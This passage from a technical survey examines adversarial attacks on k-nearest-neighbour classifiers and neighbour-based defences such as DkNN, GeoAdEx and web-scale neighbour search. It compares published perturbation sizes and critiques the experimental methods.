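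When the attack also updates η at every step, both hinges stay active all the way to the boundary. Their gradients add up to 2(a − b) = (−4, 0), as they did with the sum of squared distances, so every descent step moves right, perpendicular to the boundary.

Δ matters more here than its size suggests. When the threshold is current, a lies exactly at distance η, so its term would be zero without Δ. Software usually treats the slope of a hinge at that point as zero, in which case a would contribute nothing to the gradient and the result would be 1.80 instead of 1.00. Δ matters less when the threshold is updated only every 20 steps, as in Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, because the distance to a can then fall below the stored threshold and activate the hinge without Δ.

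The example also shows how c determines whether the input crosses the boundary. The two hinges push the input to the right with a constant strength of 4, and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 2c times the distance moved. These forces balance when the input has moved 2/c, so with c = 4 it stops halfway to the boundary. Any c below 2 lets it cross, and the binary search is used to find such values.

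Updating the guides matters once class A has a second sample, at (1, 4), which raised the true minimum to 1.51. That sample is the nearest neighbour at the start, so the first guides are (1, 4) and b, and the input moves steeply downwards, perpendicular to their bisector. At about (0.23, 2.07), a becomes the nearest sample. With fixed guides, the hinge for (1, 4) then turns off, only b pulls the input, and it reaches the boundary after a perturbation of 2.09, which is worse than the straight line. If the attack updates the guides at every step, the correct-class guide alternates between a and (1, 4), and the input slides along their bisector to the corner (1, 1.875), which is the true minimum.

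The 2020 attack resembles the exact method for k = 1. In the dual solution that Wang and colleagues compute, the shortest perturbation is a weighted sum of vectors that point from correct-class samples to one wrong-class sample. While the wrong-class guide stays the same and both hinges are active, each step of the 2020 attack adds a small multiple of one such vector. The attack can therefore reach the exact solution, but the multiples are not guaranteed to add up to the right weights.

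### Threes and fives

Sitawarin and Wagner compared attacks on full-size MNIST images of threes and fives, with 1,000 training samples per class. They used m = k + 1, p = 20 and q = 3, which means four starting points in all. The running times are for 100 images.

| k | Attack | Mean ℓ2 norm | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact region-based | 2.4753 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Region-based, 50 cells | 2.4753 | 2 hours |
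| 1 | 2019 attack | 3.4337 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 2020 attack | 2.7475 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Region-based, 50 cells | 2.9857 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 2019 attack | 3.9132 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 2020 attack | 2.9671 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Region-based, 50 cells | 3.2473 | 44 hours |
| 5 | 2019 attack | 3.9757 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 2020 attack | 3.0913 | 5 minutes |

For k = 1, the 2020 attack removed a little over 70% of the 2019 attack's excess length, leaving perturbations 11% longer than the minimum. Aiming at the wrong training sample probably isn't the main cause of the remaining excess, because Wang and colleagues had found that solving the exact program for the nearest wrong-class sample alone made perturbations only 3% too long, though they used the full training set. The 20 steps between updates and the limited search over c are more likely causes, but the 2020 paper doesn't examine them.

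The time comparison for k = 1 overstates the gradient attack's speed advantage over exact attacks, because the 30 hours are for Yang and colleagues' exact attack, run with a general-purpose solver. Wang and colleagues' exact attack took about three minutes for 100 images on the full MNIST training set, which is thirty times as large as the one in this comparison. The hardware was different, but there seems to be little reason to use an approximate attack on plain kNN with k = 1.

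The 2020 attack has an advantage over the region-based shortcut for larger k. At k = 3, its perturbations were only 0.6% shorter than the shortcut's, a practical tie, but the shortcut took 11 hours. At k = 5, its perturbations were 5% shorter, and it took about 0.2% of the time. The shortcut slows down because each cell has more constraints as k grows, whereas the 2020 attack only has a few more guides.

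The results also bear on whether a larger k makes kNN harder to fool. With the shortcut, the mean perturbation increases by 31% from k = 1 to k = 5. The 2020 attack finds perturbations at k = 5 that average 3.0913, which is 25% above the exact value for k = 1. At least part of the apparent gain in robustness therefore arose because the shortcut missed smaller perturbations. It is unknown how much of the remaining 25% is real, because 3.0913 is only an upper bound on the true mean minimum.

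Sitawarin and Wagner also tested both attacks on plain kNN, with k = 5 and the full MNIST training set. The 2020 attack succeeded on all 100 images with a mean perturbation norm of 2.1869. The 2019 attack failed on three images, and its mean norm on the other 97 was 3.3185, about 52% higher.

### Which change made the difference

The 2020 paper compares the complete new attack with the complete old one. It has no ablation (an experiment that removes one change at a time), so its results can't show how much each change contributed. The new attack also takes five times as long, partly because it runs from four starting points instead of one, and Sitawarin and Wagner did not test the old attack with the same amount of computing time.

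Some of the improvement may arise because the old attack used a sigmoid meant for cosine distance, while these tests used Euclidean distance. Sitawarin and Wagner did not include their 2019 version without the sigmoid in the comparison. Removing guides after a success, one of the changes, cannot have helped on threes and fives, because the attack started with m = k + 1, the lowest value it allows for odd k.

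The two-sample example suggests that adding guides from the correct class matters most when η is updated, where it shortens the perturbation from 1.80 to 1.00. With both kinds of guides, updating η shortens it only from 1.015 to 1.00. But the example has just one possible voter from each class, so it is weak evidence of the relative importance of these changes among thousands of training images.

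Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduce another attack in *ASK*. It compares the input's average similarity to K guides from the correct class with its average similarity to K guides from each other class, then changes the input to make the correct class look less likely. They tested it on kNN votes in hidden layers of an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 out of 255.

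Choosing the nearest samples as guides made the attack stronger. In one layer, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 35.1% with the nearest samples and 46.4% with random guides. In the next tested layer, the difference was much smaller, at 36.7% against 39.2%. Even with random guides, the attack was stronger than the 2019 attack, which left accuracies of 60.7% and 50.8%. Choosing nearby guides therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement in the first of these layers and less than a fifth in the second. The rest comes from the other differences between the attacks, including the loss and the use of guides from every class.

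The number of guides mattered less. With five guides from the correct class in the second of these layers, accuracy under attack was 42.3% with one guide from each other class, 36.9% with three, and 35.9% with nine. These experiments test the ASK loss, not the 2020 hinge, and Wang, Chen and colleagues compare their attack only with the 2019 version. The results support using nearby guides in general, but they don't measure the effect of updating them.

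### GeoAdEx: searching outwards through the cells

Because the 2020 attack gives no guarantee, a long perturbation may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the descent went wrong. Sitawarin and colleagues returned to the Voronoi cells in 2021 to find shorter perturbations for k above 1. Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, does not choose a set of cells in advance. It starts in the cell that contains z and works outwards, always through the closest wall it has found but not yet crossed:

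1. It finds the k nearest neighbours of z, which define the starting cell, and computes the distance from z to each wall of that cell. It puts the walls in a queue, sorted by distance.
2. It takes the closest wall from the queue and looks at the cell behind it. If it has visited that cell before, it takes the next wall.
3. If the new cell has the same label as z, it computes the distances from z to that cell's walls, adds them to the queue and returns to step 2.
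4. If the new cell has a different label, the search ends, and the distance to the wall is the length of the minimum perturbation.

The search can stop at the first cell with a different label because walls leave the queue in order of distance. On its way to the nearest adversarial point, a straight line from z crosses only walls that are closer to z than that point is. The search therefore crosses all these walls and discovers the final one before it takes a more distant wall from the queue. Sitawarin and colleagues take the formal proof from a similar algorithm for piecewise linear neural networks, whose input space also divides into convex polyhedra.

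The earlier example with samples on a line shows how GeoAdEx avoids the error of the region-based shortcut. Class A has samples at 0, 1 and 2, class B has samples at 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, k is 3 and z is 1. The starting cell, with voters 0, 1 and 2, has a single wall at 2.25, where 4.5 replaces 0. In the next cell, the voters are 1, 2 and 4.5, so class A still has the majority. That cell ends at 3.25, where 5.5 replaces 1, giving class B the majority. GeoAdEx therefore returns a distance of 3.25 − 1 = 2.25, which is the true minimum, while the shortcut returned a distance of 3.25.

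If the search stops early, the distance to the last wall taken from the queue is still a lower bound on the minimum, because the search has already processed every closer wall. In the example, stopping after the first wall would prove that no perturbation shorter than 1.25 changes the label. The distance to an adversarial example found by another attack gives an upper bound.

### Making the search affordable

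Crossing a wall replaces exactly one of the k voters, so a cell has at most k(n − k) walls, one for each pair of an outgoing and an incoming voter. With 2,000 training samples and k = 3, there are 5,991 pairs to check per cell. Most pairs produce no wall, because the bisector of the two samples does not touch the cell. GeoAdEx checks each pair by trying to solve a quadratic program for the distance from z to the part of the bisector that belongs to the cell. If the program has no solution, there is no wall. GeoAdEx uses the same dual method that Wang and colleagues used for k = 1.

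Sitawarin and colleagues prove that an incoming voter must be next to at least one current voter in the ordinary (k = 1) Voronoi diagram, which rules out many pairs beforehand. On the line above, 4.5 can join 0, 1 and 2 because its cell borders that of 2, whereas 5.5 cannot join yet. If no ordinary cell has more than ℓ neighbours, there are at most k²ℓ pairs to check, which saves time when ℓ is small compared with n/k. In high dimensions, however, a cell can border a large share of the others, and finding those neighbours takes a lot of computation.

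The version that Sitawarin and colleagues tested therefore approximates the ordinary neighbours of a training sample by the 20 samples closest to it. For k = 3, this leaves at most 180 pairs per cell. The algorithm can now miss a wall, and with it a nearby cell, so it loses both the guarantee of optimality and the lower bound. Its adversarial examples are still genuine, because it checks every wall that leads to a different label against the full set of constraints. The researchers argue that the algorithm may still reach a missed cell from another side.

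GeoAdEx also runs the 2020 attack first. It uses the length of that attack's perturbation as the initial limit for its search and ignores any wall farther away. If the search runs out of time, GeoAdEx returns the best perturbation found so far, which may be the one from the 2020 attack.

### GeoAdEx against the 2020 attack

Sitawarin and colleagues tested four attacks on seven datasets, most of them from the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Gaussian is synthetic, with two overlapping classes in 20 dimensions. Letters has 26 classes. The only image dataset, fmnist06, contains two classes of Fashion-MNIST reduced to 25 features, so the tests do not show whether GeoAdEx copes with the 784 pixels of a full image. Each result is an average over ten random splits into training and test data, with 100 test points per split. The mean ℓ2 norms for the 2020 attack and GeoAdEx were:

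| Dataset | k = 3: 2020 attack | k = 3: GeoAdEx | k = 5: 2020 attack | k = 5: GeoAdEx | k = 7: 2020 attack | k = 7: GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.4242 | 0.3646 | 0.4748 | 0.4608 | 0.5110 | 0.5134 |
| Covtype | 0.1931 | 0.1448 | 0.2281 | 0.1856 | 0.2528 | 0.2153 |
| Diabetes | 0.1055 | 0.0786 | 0.1215 | 0.1021 | 0.1259 | 0.1202 |
| Fourclass | 0.1079 | 0.1073 | 0.1087 | 0.1066 | 0.1129 | 0.1109 |
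| Gaussian | 0.0442 | 0.0426 | 0.0463 | 0.0401 | 0.0463 | 0.0425 |
| Letters | 0.1128 | 0.1091 | 0.1134 | 0.1130 | 0.1127 | 0.1151 |
| fmnist06 | 0.1554 | 0.1509 | 0.1648 | 0.1632 | 0.1662 | 0.1692 |

At k = 3, GeoAdEx found shorter perturbations than the 2020 attack on every dataset, by 11% on average and 25% on Covtype and Diabetes. Since GeoAdEx's adversarial examples are genuine, the 2020 attack's perturbations on those two datasets must have been at least a third longer than the minimum. The excess on MNIST threes and fives at k = 1 was much smaller, at 11%, so the MNIST figure should not be taken as typical.

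GeoAdEx's average lead falls to 8% at k = 5 and 4% at k = 7. The two attacks' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on three datasets at k = 3, but they overlap on all seven datasets at k = 7. A larger k produces more cells and more walls per cell, so the search probably covers less of the space before it runs out of time.

At k = 7, GeoAdEx has slightly longer perturbations than the 2020 attack on three datasets. This is odd, because GeoAdEx starts its search from the 2020 attack's result and can only improve on it. The initial run may have used fewer steps than the version in the table, or the difference may come from the random noise at the start of the attack. Either way, differences of 1% or 2% in this table are too small to rank the attacks.

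The two older cell-based attacks did worse than the 2020 attack on every dataset at every k. The difference was largest on Gaussian at k = 7, where the shortcut of Yang and colleagues needed 0.2204 and the greedy method of Wang and colleagues 0.1570, compared with 0.0463 for the 2020 attack. The classes in this dataset overlap so much that kNN has low accuracy and cells with different labels are mixed together, so a small cell of another class often lies very close to the input. The older methods choose cells by looking for wrong-class training samples and can easily miss this small cell.

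Sitawarin and colleagues expected an outward search to do best in this situation. They tested this by varying the distance between the centres of the two Gaussian classes, with k = 5. GeoAdEx's lead over all the other attacks was much larger when the classes were close. On the real datasets, with k = 3, it also beat the two older cell-based attacks most clearly where the classes overlapped most.

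GeoAdEx took three to seven times as long as the 2020 attack on most of the datasets at k = 3. For a fairer comparison, Sitawarin and colleagues ran the attacks with different time limits on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes. With about one second per input, at least one of the other attacks was faster and better than GeoAdEx on Australian and Diabetes. With more time, GeoAdEx beat the second-best attack by 10% on Australian, 15% on Covtype and 20% on Diabetes.

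The other attacks gained little or nothing from extra time in most settings. For the 2020 attack, the extra time went into more gradient steps, a finer search over c, and more frequent checks and updates of the threshold. Stale thresholds and too few steps are therefore unlikely to be the main reason its perturbations are too long on these datasets. The descent probably settles in the wrong part of the boundary. More starting points might help, but the experiments did not vary their number.

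## Testing defences built on nearest neighbours again with a stronger attack

Sitawarin and Wagner also ran their 2020 attack on three defences that combine a neural network with a neighbour search. These were Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which takes votes in every layer, single-layer deep kNN, which they had proposed a year earlier, and a defence from Facebook AI that searches billions of web images. In earlier tests, all three had looked clearly more robust than an ordinary network. The new attack removed much of that advantage, and all of it for the web-image defence.

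### One vote on the last convolutional layer

Single-layer deep kNN passes an image through a trained network, takes the output of the last of its three convolutional layers, and classifies the image by a vote among the k nearest training samples in that layer. Sitawarin and Wagner used Euclidean distance and k = 75. They reasoned that a robust network has trouble separating similar images from different classes because its output can't change abruptly, whereas the result of a vote can change abruptly between two nearby points. The network would therefore provide representations that small perturbations barely move, and the vote would provide the accuracy.

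They tried this on MNIST with networks trained in several ways. The table gives clean accuracy and the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to change the label for four of these networks. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images without seeing labels.

| Network | Accuracy alone | Norm alone | Accuracy with kNN | Norm with kNN |
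|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.78% | 1.47 | 98.70% | 2.11 |
| Input mixup | 98.87% | 0.61 | 98.12% | 2.07 |
| Adversarially trained (ℓ2) | 94.70% | 2.91 | 97.26% | 3.04 |
| Autoencoder | – | – | 95.09% | 3.07 |

Their main claim for MNIST was that fooling the autoencoder took a perturbation with a norm of 3.07, compared with 2.3 for the best earlier defence they cite. On CIFAR-10, adding kNN to an adversarially trained network raised this norm from 1.24 to 2.30 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Adding kNN to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network made it easier to fool, reducing the norm from 0.21 to 0.14.

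The two norm columns come from different attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the networks without kNN using the Carlini-Wagner attack, which relies on the network's scores, and the kNN versions using their 2019 attack without its sigmoid. If the 2019 attack came less close to the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, the kNN vote would seem to add robustness even if it added none. The mixup network's norm more than tripled with the vote, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how close the 2019 attack came to that minimum.

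They had evidence that the gradient attack could fail badly. A network adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm at first seemed very robust with kNN. They then tried the boundary attack, a decision-based attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. This attack is very slow, so they ran it on only 100 images. It did not always succeed, but it found perturbations with a mean norm of about 2.0, much smaller than those from the gradient attack. They attributed the network's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

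The gradient attack beat the boundary attack on the autoencoder, and the two were about equal on average on the ℓ2-trained network. Sitawarin and Wagner took this as a sign that these models did not have the same problem. This is weak evidence, because two attacks can agree on average while both find perturbations well above the minimum size.

One version of the defence, which uses k = 1 and a network that never increases the distance between two inputs, has a guarantee that holds against any attack. Let m be the distance from the input's representation to the nearest sample of another class, minus the distance to the nearest sample of the correct class. A perturbation of length r moves the representation by at most r, so it changes each distance by at most r and m by at most 2r. The label therefore can't change until r reaches m/2. On the network's first layer, this bound averaged 0.86.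 It certified 80% of test images against perturbations of up to 0.5, and 36% against perturbations of up to 1.

The 2019 attack needed a perturbation of 1.82 on the same model, about twice the bound. Part of the difference arises because the bound is loose. In the two-sample example from the start, the distances are 3 and 3.61, so m/2 is 0.30, while the true minimum is 1. The bisector bound of Wang and colleagues gives exactly 1 there and is never smaller than m/2. It would also apply to this kind of network, because the pixels must change by at least as much as the representation does.

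### Searching billions of web images

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, assume that an adversarial perturbation moves an image away from the set of images that could occur naturally. Their defence replaces the suspicious image with its 50 nearest neighbours in a database of web images and averages the class probabilities that the network assigns to those neighbours. The web images have no reliable labels, so the network classifies them all in advance.

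The defence searches using the output of one late layer of a ResNet-50, a standard image network. It averages this output over image positions, then reduces it to 256 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA). Dubey and colleagues used a more compressed representation for the largest database, which held 50 billion images.

They tested the defence on ImageNet with PGD and limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 6% of the image's own norm. The attacker ignored the neighbour search and attacked either the same network or a smaller one. The accuracies were:

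| Database | Clean images | Attack on the same network | Attack on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Web images with matching hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Random web images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Dubey and colleagues claimed robustness comparable to the best defences of the time, but only against attackers who don't have the database. They also designed two attacks for attackers who do. One adds the loss gradients of the input's 50 neighbours to the input's own gradient, which pushes the input in a direction that would make the network misclassify those neighbours. But the neighbours are fixed images with stored predictions, so this has no direct effect on what the defence returns.

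The other attack works on the representation, changing the input so that the squared distances to its original neighbours grow. (The printed formula differentiates with respect to the neighbour instead of the input, presumably by mistake.) In the terms used for the 2019 attack, all its guides have weight −1, and there is no guide from another class to pull the input towards that class. In the two-sample example, with z at (0, 3) and a at (0, 0), moving away from a takes the input straight up, and it never reaches the boundary.

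Even against these attacks, the defence gave only limited robustness when the attacker had the full database. Accuracy also fell as the attacker's database grew or overlapped more with the defender's. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the defence fails in the pure white-box setting. They think it may still be practical, because an attacker would struggle to get the same hundreds of millions of images.

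### Fitting the loss to each defence

The 2020 attack needs only a differentiable distance between the altered input and each guide sample. For the DkNN, Sitawarin and Wagner sum the hinge loss over the layers, as they did with the sigmoid in 2019. They again take all guides from the first layer, although the nearest samples in later layers may be different. For single-layer deep kNN, the sum includes only that layer.

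Dubey and colleagues' defence measures distance after PCA. Let φ(x) be the averaged layer outputs and A the PCA matrix. PCA also subtracts the training-set mean from every output, but the mean cancels when two outputs are compared, so the distance is

$$\big\|A\,\big(\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\big)\big\|_2.$$

The matrix A is a linear map applied after a differentiable network, so the attack can differentiate this distance too. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at z + δ, the gradient of the squared distance to a guide $x_i$ is

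$$2\,J^{\top}A^{\top}A\,\big(\phi(z+\delta)-\phi(x_i)\big).$$

Leaving out A would weaken the attack. Suppose the averaged outputs of the input and a guide differ by (1, 5), and PCA keeps only the first coordinate. The defence then measures a distance of 1. The gradient of a loss on the full outputs would be five times as large in the second coordinate, which does not affect the neighbour search.

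The loss counts the guides' labels, whereas this defence averages the network's predictions for the neighbours. On MNIST the predictions should rarely differ from the labels, because the network classifies almost every digit correctly.

### The ranking after the new attack

Sitawarin and Wagner built all the defences on the same small network, trained on the full MNIST training set. They also repeated each test with an adversarially trained copy of the network. For each model, they attacked the first 100 test images that it classified correctly. They attacked the two networks without kNN with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The mean ℓ2 norms were:

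| Model | Clean accuracy | Carlini-Wagner | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | 1.3970 | – | – |
| DkNN | 98.77% | – | 1.9933 | 1.7539 |
| Single-layer deep kNN | 99.10% | – | 2.0964 | 1.5184 |
| Dubey and colleagues | 98.38% | – | 2.0057 | 1.2606 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | – | – | – |
| … attacked directly | – | 2.8263 | – | – |
| … with DkNN | 97.73% | – | 2.6792 | 2.4632 |
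| … with single-layer deep kNN | 98.71% | – | 2.9345 | 2.2992 |
| … with Dubey and colleagues | 96.80% | – | 2.6985 | 2.3979 |

With the 2019 attack, the perturbations required to fool the three defences on the ordinary network were within about 5% of each other in size, and all were more than 40% larger than those required for the network alone. The 2020 attack reduced their size by 12% for the DkNN, 28% for single-layer deep kNN and 37% for Dubey and colleagues' web-search defence. Fooling the DkNN still takes perturbations 26% larger than fooling the network alone, but the perturbations are only 9% larger for single-layer deep kNN and are 10% smaller for the web-search defence.

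These averages probably understate the improvement on single-layer deep kNN. The 2020 attack succeeded on every image, but the 2019 attack failed on 6% of its images, or 3% with the adversarially trained network, and its average leaves out those failures.

The results for adversarial training changed the most. Under the 2019 attack, single-layer deep kNN on the adversarially trained network scored 2.9345, higher than the 2.8263 of the network alone. This appeared to support the claim, made in the 2019 paper on the defence, that the vote adds robustness to adversarial training. The 2020 attack cut the score to 2.2992, the lowest of the three defences on that network, and none of the three now beats adversarial training alone.

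All these figures are upper bounds on the true minimum, so a lower one doesn't prove that a model is less robust. The ordinary network's true average may also be below 1.3970. But the Carlini-Wagner attack was made for networks like this one and differentiates their actual scores, so its result is probably closer to the minimum than that of any attack on a vote. The DkNN's remaining advantage is also uncertain, because a stronger attack might remove it, especially one that chose guides separately for each layer. Li and colleagues reported a mean of 1.49 for the DkNN using a learned imitation of the vote, though in a different test.

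The neighbour vote seems to improve accuracy. On the adversarially trained network, single-layer deep kNN was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the network alone. It was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, and fooling it took perturbations 65% larger than those that fooled the ordinary network. Milder adversarial training might offer a similar compromise without a neighbour search, but Sitawarin and Wagner did not test this.

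### What the re-test leaves open

The test of single-layer deep kNN used k = 5 instead of the original paper's k = 75, and did not include the autoencoder. The 3.07 figure that made the defence look better than its rivals therefore still comes from the older attack. The 2.30 figure for CIFAR-10 does too, because the re-test used only MNIST.

The version of Dubey and colleagues' defence that Sitawarin and Wagner attacked also differs a good deal from the original. It searches MNIST training images instead of web images, and it gives every neighbour the same weight. Equal weighting was the weakest of the three rules Dubey and colleagues tried on ImageNet. When the attacker used the same network, it reached 41.5% accuracy, compared with 46.2% for the best rule. The new version joins the outputs of three layers and reduces them to 64 numbers, whereas the original searches with one layer at a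 time. Dubey and colleagues had suggested combining layers as future work.

The size of the database may matter more than any of this. In the ImageNet tests, each doubling of the database raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points, which a test on MNIST can't reproduce. The perturbations also differ in relative size. A typical MNIST image has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so a perturbation of norm 1.26 is about 14% of that, more than twice the 6% allowed on ImageNet.

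Sitawarin and Wagner searched carefully for good settings of their version of the defence, including the layers, the pooling, the reduced dimension and k. They say their attack is clearly better than the ones Dubey and colleagues used, so it is hard to know whether the ImageNet defence improves robustness, but they do not conclude that it must fail. Dubey and colleagues had already conceded the white-box case, so the MNIST result does not contradict their claims about attackers without the database.

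### High credibility needs visible changes

The DkNN did better when Sitawarin and Wagner also required the adversarial examples to have high credibility. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation, which wins the vote narrowly, so its examples normally have very low credibility. To add the requirement, they changed only the rule for saving a result, keeping an example only if a large share of its neighbours came from the target class.

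| Requirement | Credibility | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | very low | 1.7539 |
| About 98% of neighbours from the target class | 0.275 or more | 3.3920 |
| All neighbours from the target class | 1 | 4.0323 |

Perturbations of this size are clearly visible, and the altered images contain features of the target digit. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility could be a good filter for ℓ2 adversarial examples on MNIST. They add that a better attack or choice of guides might prove them wrong.

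However, the filter could reject many legitimate inputs. The DkNN collects 300 votes, so when 98% agree, only about six neighbours have another label. A credibility of 0.275 at that point means that more than a quarter of ordinary calibration images have at least as many neighbours with another label. A defender who set the cut-off there could reject up to about 27% of legitimate inputs. Requiring full credibility would reject far more, because in the 2019 tests only about 55% of clean images had a credibility above 0.9.

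The more realistic cut-off of 0.1 already lowered the DkNN's accuracy by 7.7 points in 2019. Sitawarin and Wagner do not report the perturbation needed to pass it, but it can't be larger than the 3.39 needed to pass 0.275. The attack's loss was also unchanged and still gave no reward for votes beyond the number its guides needed. An attack that optimised credibility directly could probably do better.

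### Neighbour searches in recent image models

Researchers now often use a neighbour vote to measure the quality of an image encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) uses a plain majority vote and finds that it generally classifies images better than matching them to written class names. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) weights each neighbour's vote by its similarity to the input when classifying ImageNet images. These votes measure accuracy on ordinary images, not on images altered by an attack.

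Weighting neighbours by similarity changes the attacker's problem a little. The DINO test computes the weights with a softmax at a temperature of 0.07, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 counts about four times as much as one with 0.7. The class scores therefore vary smoothly while the neighbours stay the same, and can have a useful gradient. But if all k neighbours have the same label, that class gets the whole score whatever the weights are, and the gradient is zero again. The weights therefore don't make an input well inside its class any easier to attack by plain differentiation.

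Recent robustness tests differ in how well their attacks suit the defence. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues tested a DkNN with an FGSM attack that ignored the neighbours' vote. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a related defence that labels an image by its distance to one prototype per class. Some of the prototypes depend on which class the network ranks highest, a discrete step that hides the gradient. Wang warns that standard gradient attacks would give a false sense of security, and proposes using AutoAttack as well as attacks on several substitute models, including the original network.

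Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, designed an attack on a nearest-neighbour search that produces a distance rather than a vote. The attack targets detectors that look for defects in photographs of industrial products. The detector divides an image into patches and compares each patch's embedding with those of patches from a few defect-free reference images. The farther a patch is from its nearest match, the more suspicious it is. The image's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

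Unlike a vote, this distance has a nonzero gradient, but Khan and Krawczyk argue that the gradient is too noisy because the nearest patch keeps changing during the attack. They therefore send the gradient through a small network trained to predict the distance. Their tables do not include an attack that differentiates the distance itself, so it is unclear how much this network helps.

The attack was strong enough to break the detector. It could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, and it used the locations of the defects. Khan and Krawczyk measured the chance that a defective image scores higher than a normal one, which would be 50% with random guessing. With four reference images, the attack lowered this chance from 97.5% to 25.8% on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of such photographs, so the detector usually ranked the normal image as more suspicious.

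They then added a defence that shifts the image by a few random pixels and cleans up the embeddings with another small network. This raised the figure under the same attack to 76.2%. Adapting the attack to the defence by averaging gradients over random shifts lowered it to 67.1%. The first attack did about as much damage with twice the budget.

Khan and Krawczyk say this rules out gradient masking, but one adaptive attack isn't enough to support that conclusion. On MPDD, a dataset of metal parts, the defended detector scored 76.3% on clean images and 55.4% under the adaptive attack, only slightly better than guessing.

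## Differentiable stand-ins for the neighbour vote

The guide-sample losses of 2019 and 2020 use only a few chosen training samples. An attacker can instead replace the whole vote with a smooth function that scores every class, and run an ordinary gradient attack on that function. Researchers have built such stand-ins by weighting all training samples by distance, by training a small network to predict the neighbours' labels, and by measuring the input's average similarity to each class. The attack succeeds only if the real classifier also misclassifies the altered input, so success depends heavily on how closely the stand-in matches the real classifier.

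### A weight for every training sample

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, needed a derivative for a 1-NN classifier on MNIST pixels. They replaced the choice of the nearest sample with a weighted average over the whole training set. With a temperature T added, the weight of sample $x_i$ and the score of class c are

$$w_i(x)=\frac{e^{-\|x_i-x\|_2^2/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|x_j-x\|_2^2/T}},\qquad s_c(x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}w_i(x).$$

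Their own formula has no T, which is the same as setting it to 1.

At a low temperature, the nearest sample gets almost all the weight, so the scores match the 1-NN label nearly everywhere but are also nearly flat. At a high temperature, all samples have similar weights, so which ones are close hardly affects the scores.

If the loss is $-\log s_y$ for the correct label y, its gradient works out as

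$$\nabla_x L=\frac{2}{T}\,(1-s_y)\,(\mu_{\text{other}}-\mu_y),$$

where $\mu_y$ is the weighted mean of the correct-class samples and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ that of all the others. Raising the loss moves the input in the direction from its own class's nearby samples to those of other classes. The 2020 attack gets a similar direction by pairing guides from both classes.

In the two-sample example, z = (0, 3) is at a squared distance of 9 from a and 13 from b. With T = 1, b gets a weight of 0.018 and the gradient is (0.072, 0). FGSM left z unchanged when it used only the label, but with this gradient it moves z straight to the right and succeeds once ε exceeds 1, the true minimum perturbation. With T = 0.1, the gradient shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is still enough because FGSM uses only the sign. With T = 0.03, b's weight is e⁻¹³³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so FGSM again leaves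 z unchanged.

The right temperature depends on the scale of the data. Suppose two MNIST images from different classes are 7 apart and their bisector lies 1.4 from the input. Their squared distances from the input then differ by 2 × 7 × 1.4 = 19.6. At T = 1, the farther image gets only 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the nearer one's weight, which is close to a hard 1-NN rule.

Yang and colleagues used the same kind of stand-in on very different data, with 25 features scaled to between 0 and 1, and fixed its approximation parameter at 1.0. If this parameter works like T, a training sample that differs from the input by 0.2 in every feature still gets 37% of the weight of an exact match, so thousands of samples share the vote. This probably helps explain why the attack's perturbations on MNIST 1 versus 7 were almost four times as large as the exact minimum. Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose attack used a smooth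 substitute and was tuned for raw pixels, came within about 8% of the minimum.

The formula also has no k. Raising T spreads the vote over more samples, but their number depends on how densely they lie around the input, whereas a kNN classifier always counts exactly k. Li and colleagues object that the method is not applicable when k is large.

### A small network that predicts the neighbours' labels

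Papernot and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to imitate a 1-NN classifier, assuming an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the labels. They started with 100 MNIST test images and trained a network on the labels the classifier returned. They then used the network's derivatives to create new images, had the classifier label them, and trained the network again. The best network agreed with the 1-NN classifier on 85.67% of test images. They do not report using these networks to attack the 1-NN classifier.

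AdvKNN, the attack by Li and colleagues, assumes a white-box attacker, who can look up the neighbours and train a differentiable copy of the neighbour vote on the full distribution of their labels. The copy is a single fully connected layer that takes the output of one of the network's layers and returns a probability for each class.

For an input x, let p(x) be the shares of its k neighbours in each class, t the class that wins the vote and q(x) the copy's output. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

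$$\mathcal L=\lambda\sum_x\big(-\log q_t(x)\big)+\sum_x\sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)},\qquad \lambda=0.3.$$

The first is a classification loss, which trains the copy to predict the winning class. The second, which they call consistency learning, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero only when the copy reproduces the shares exactly.

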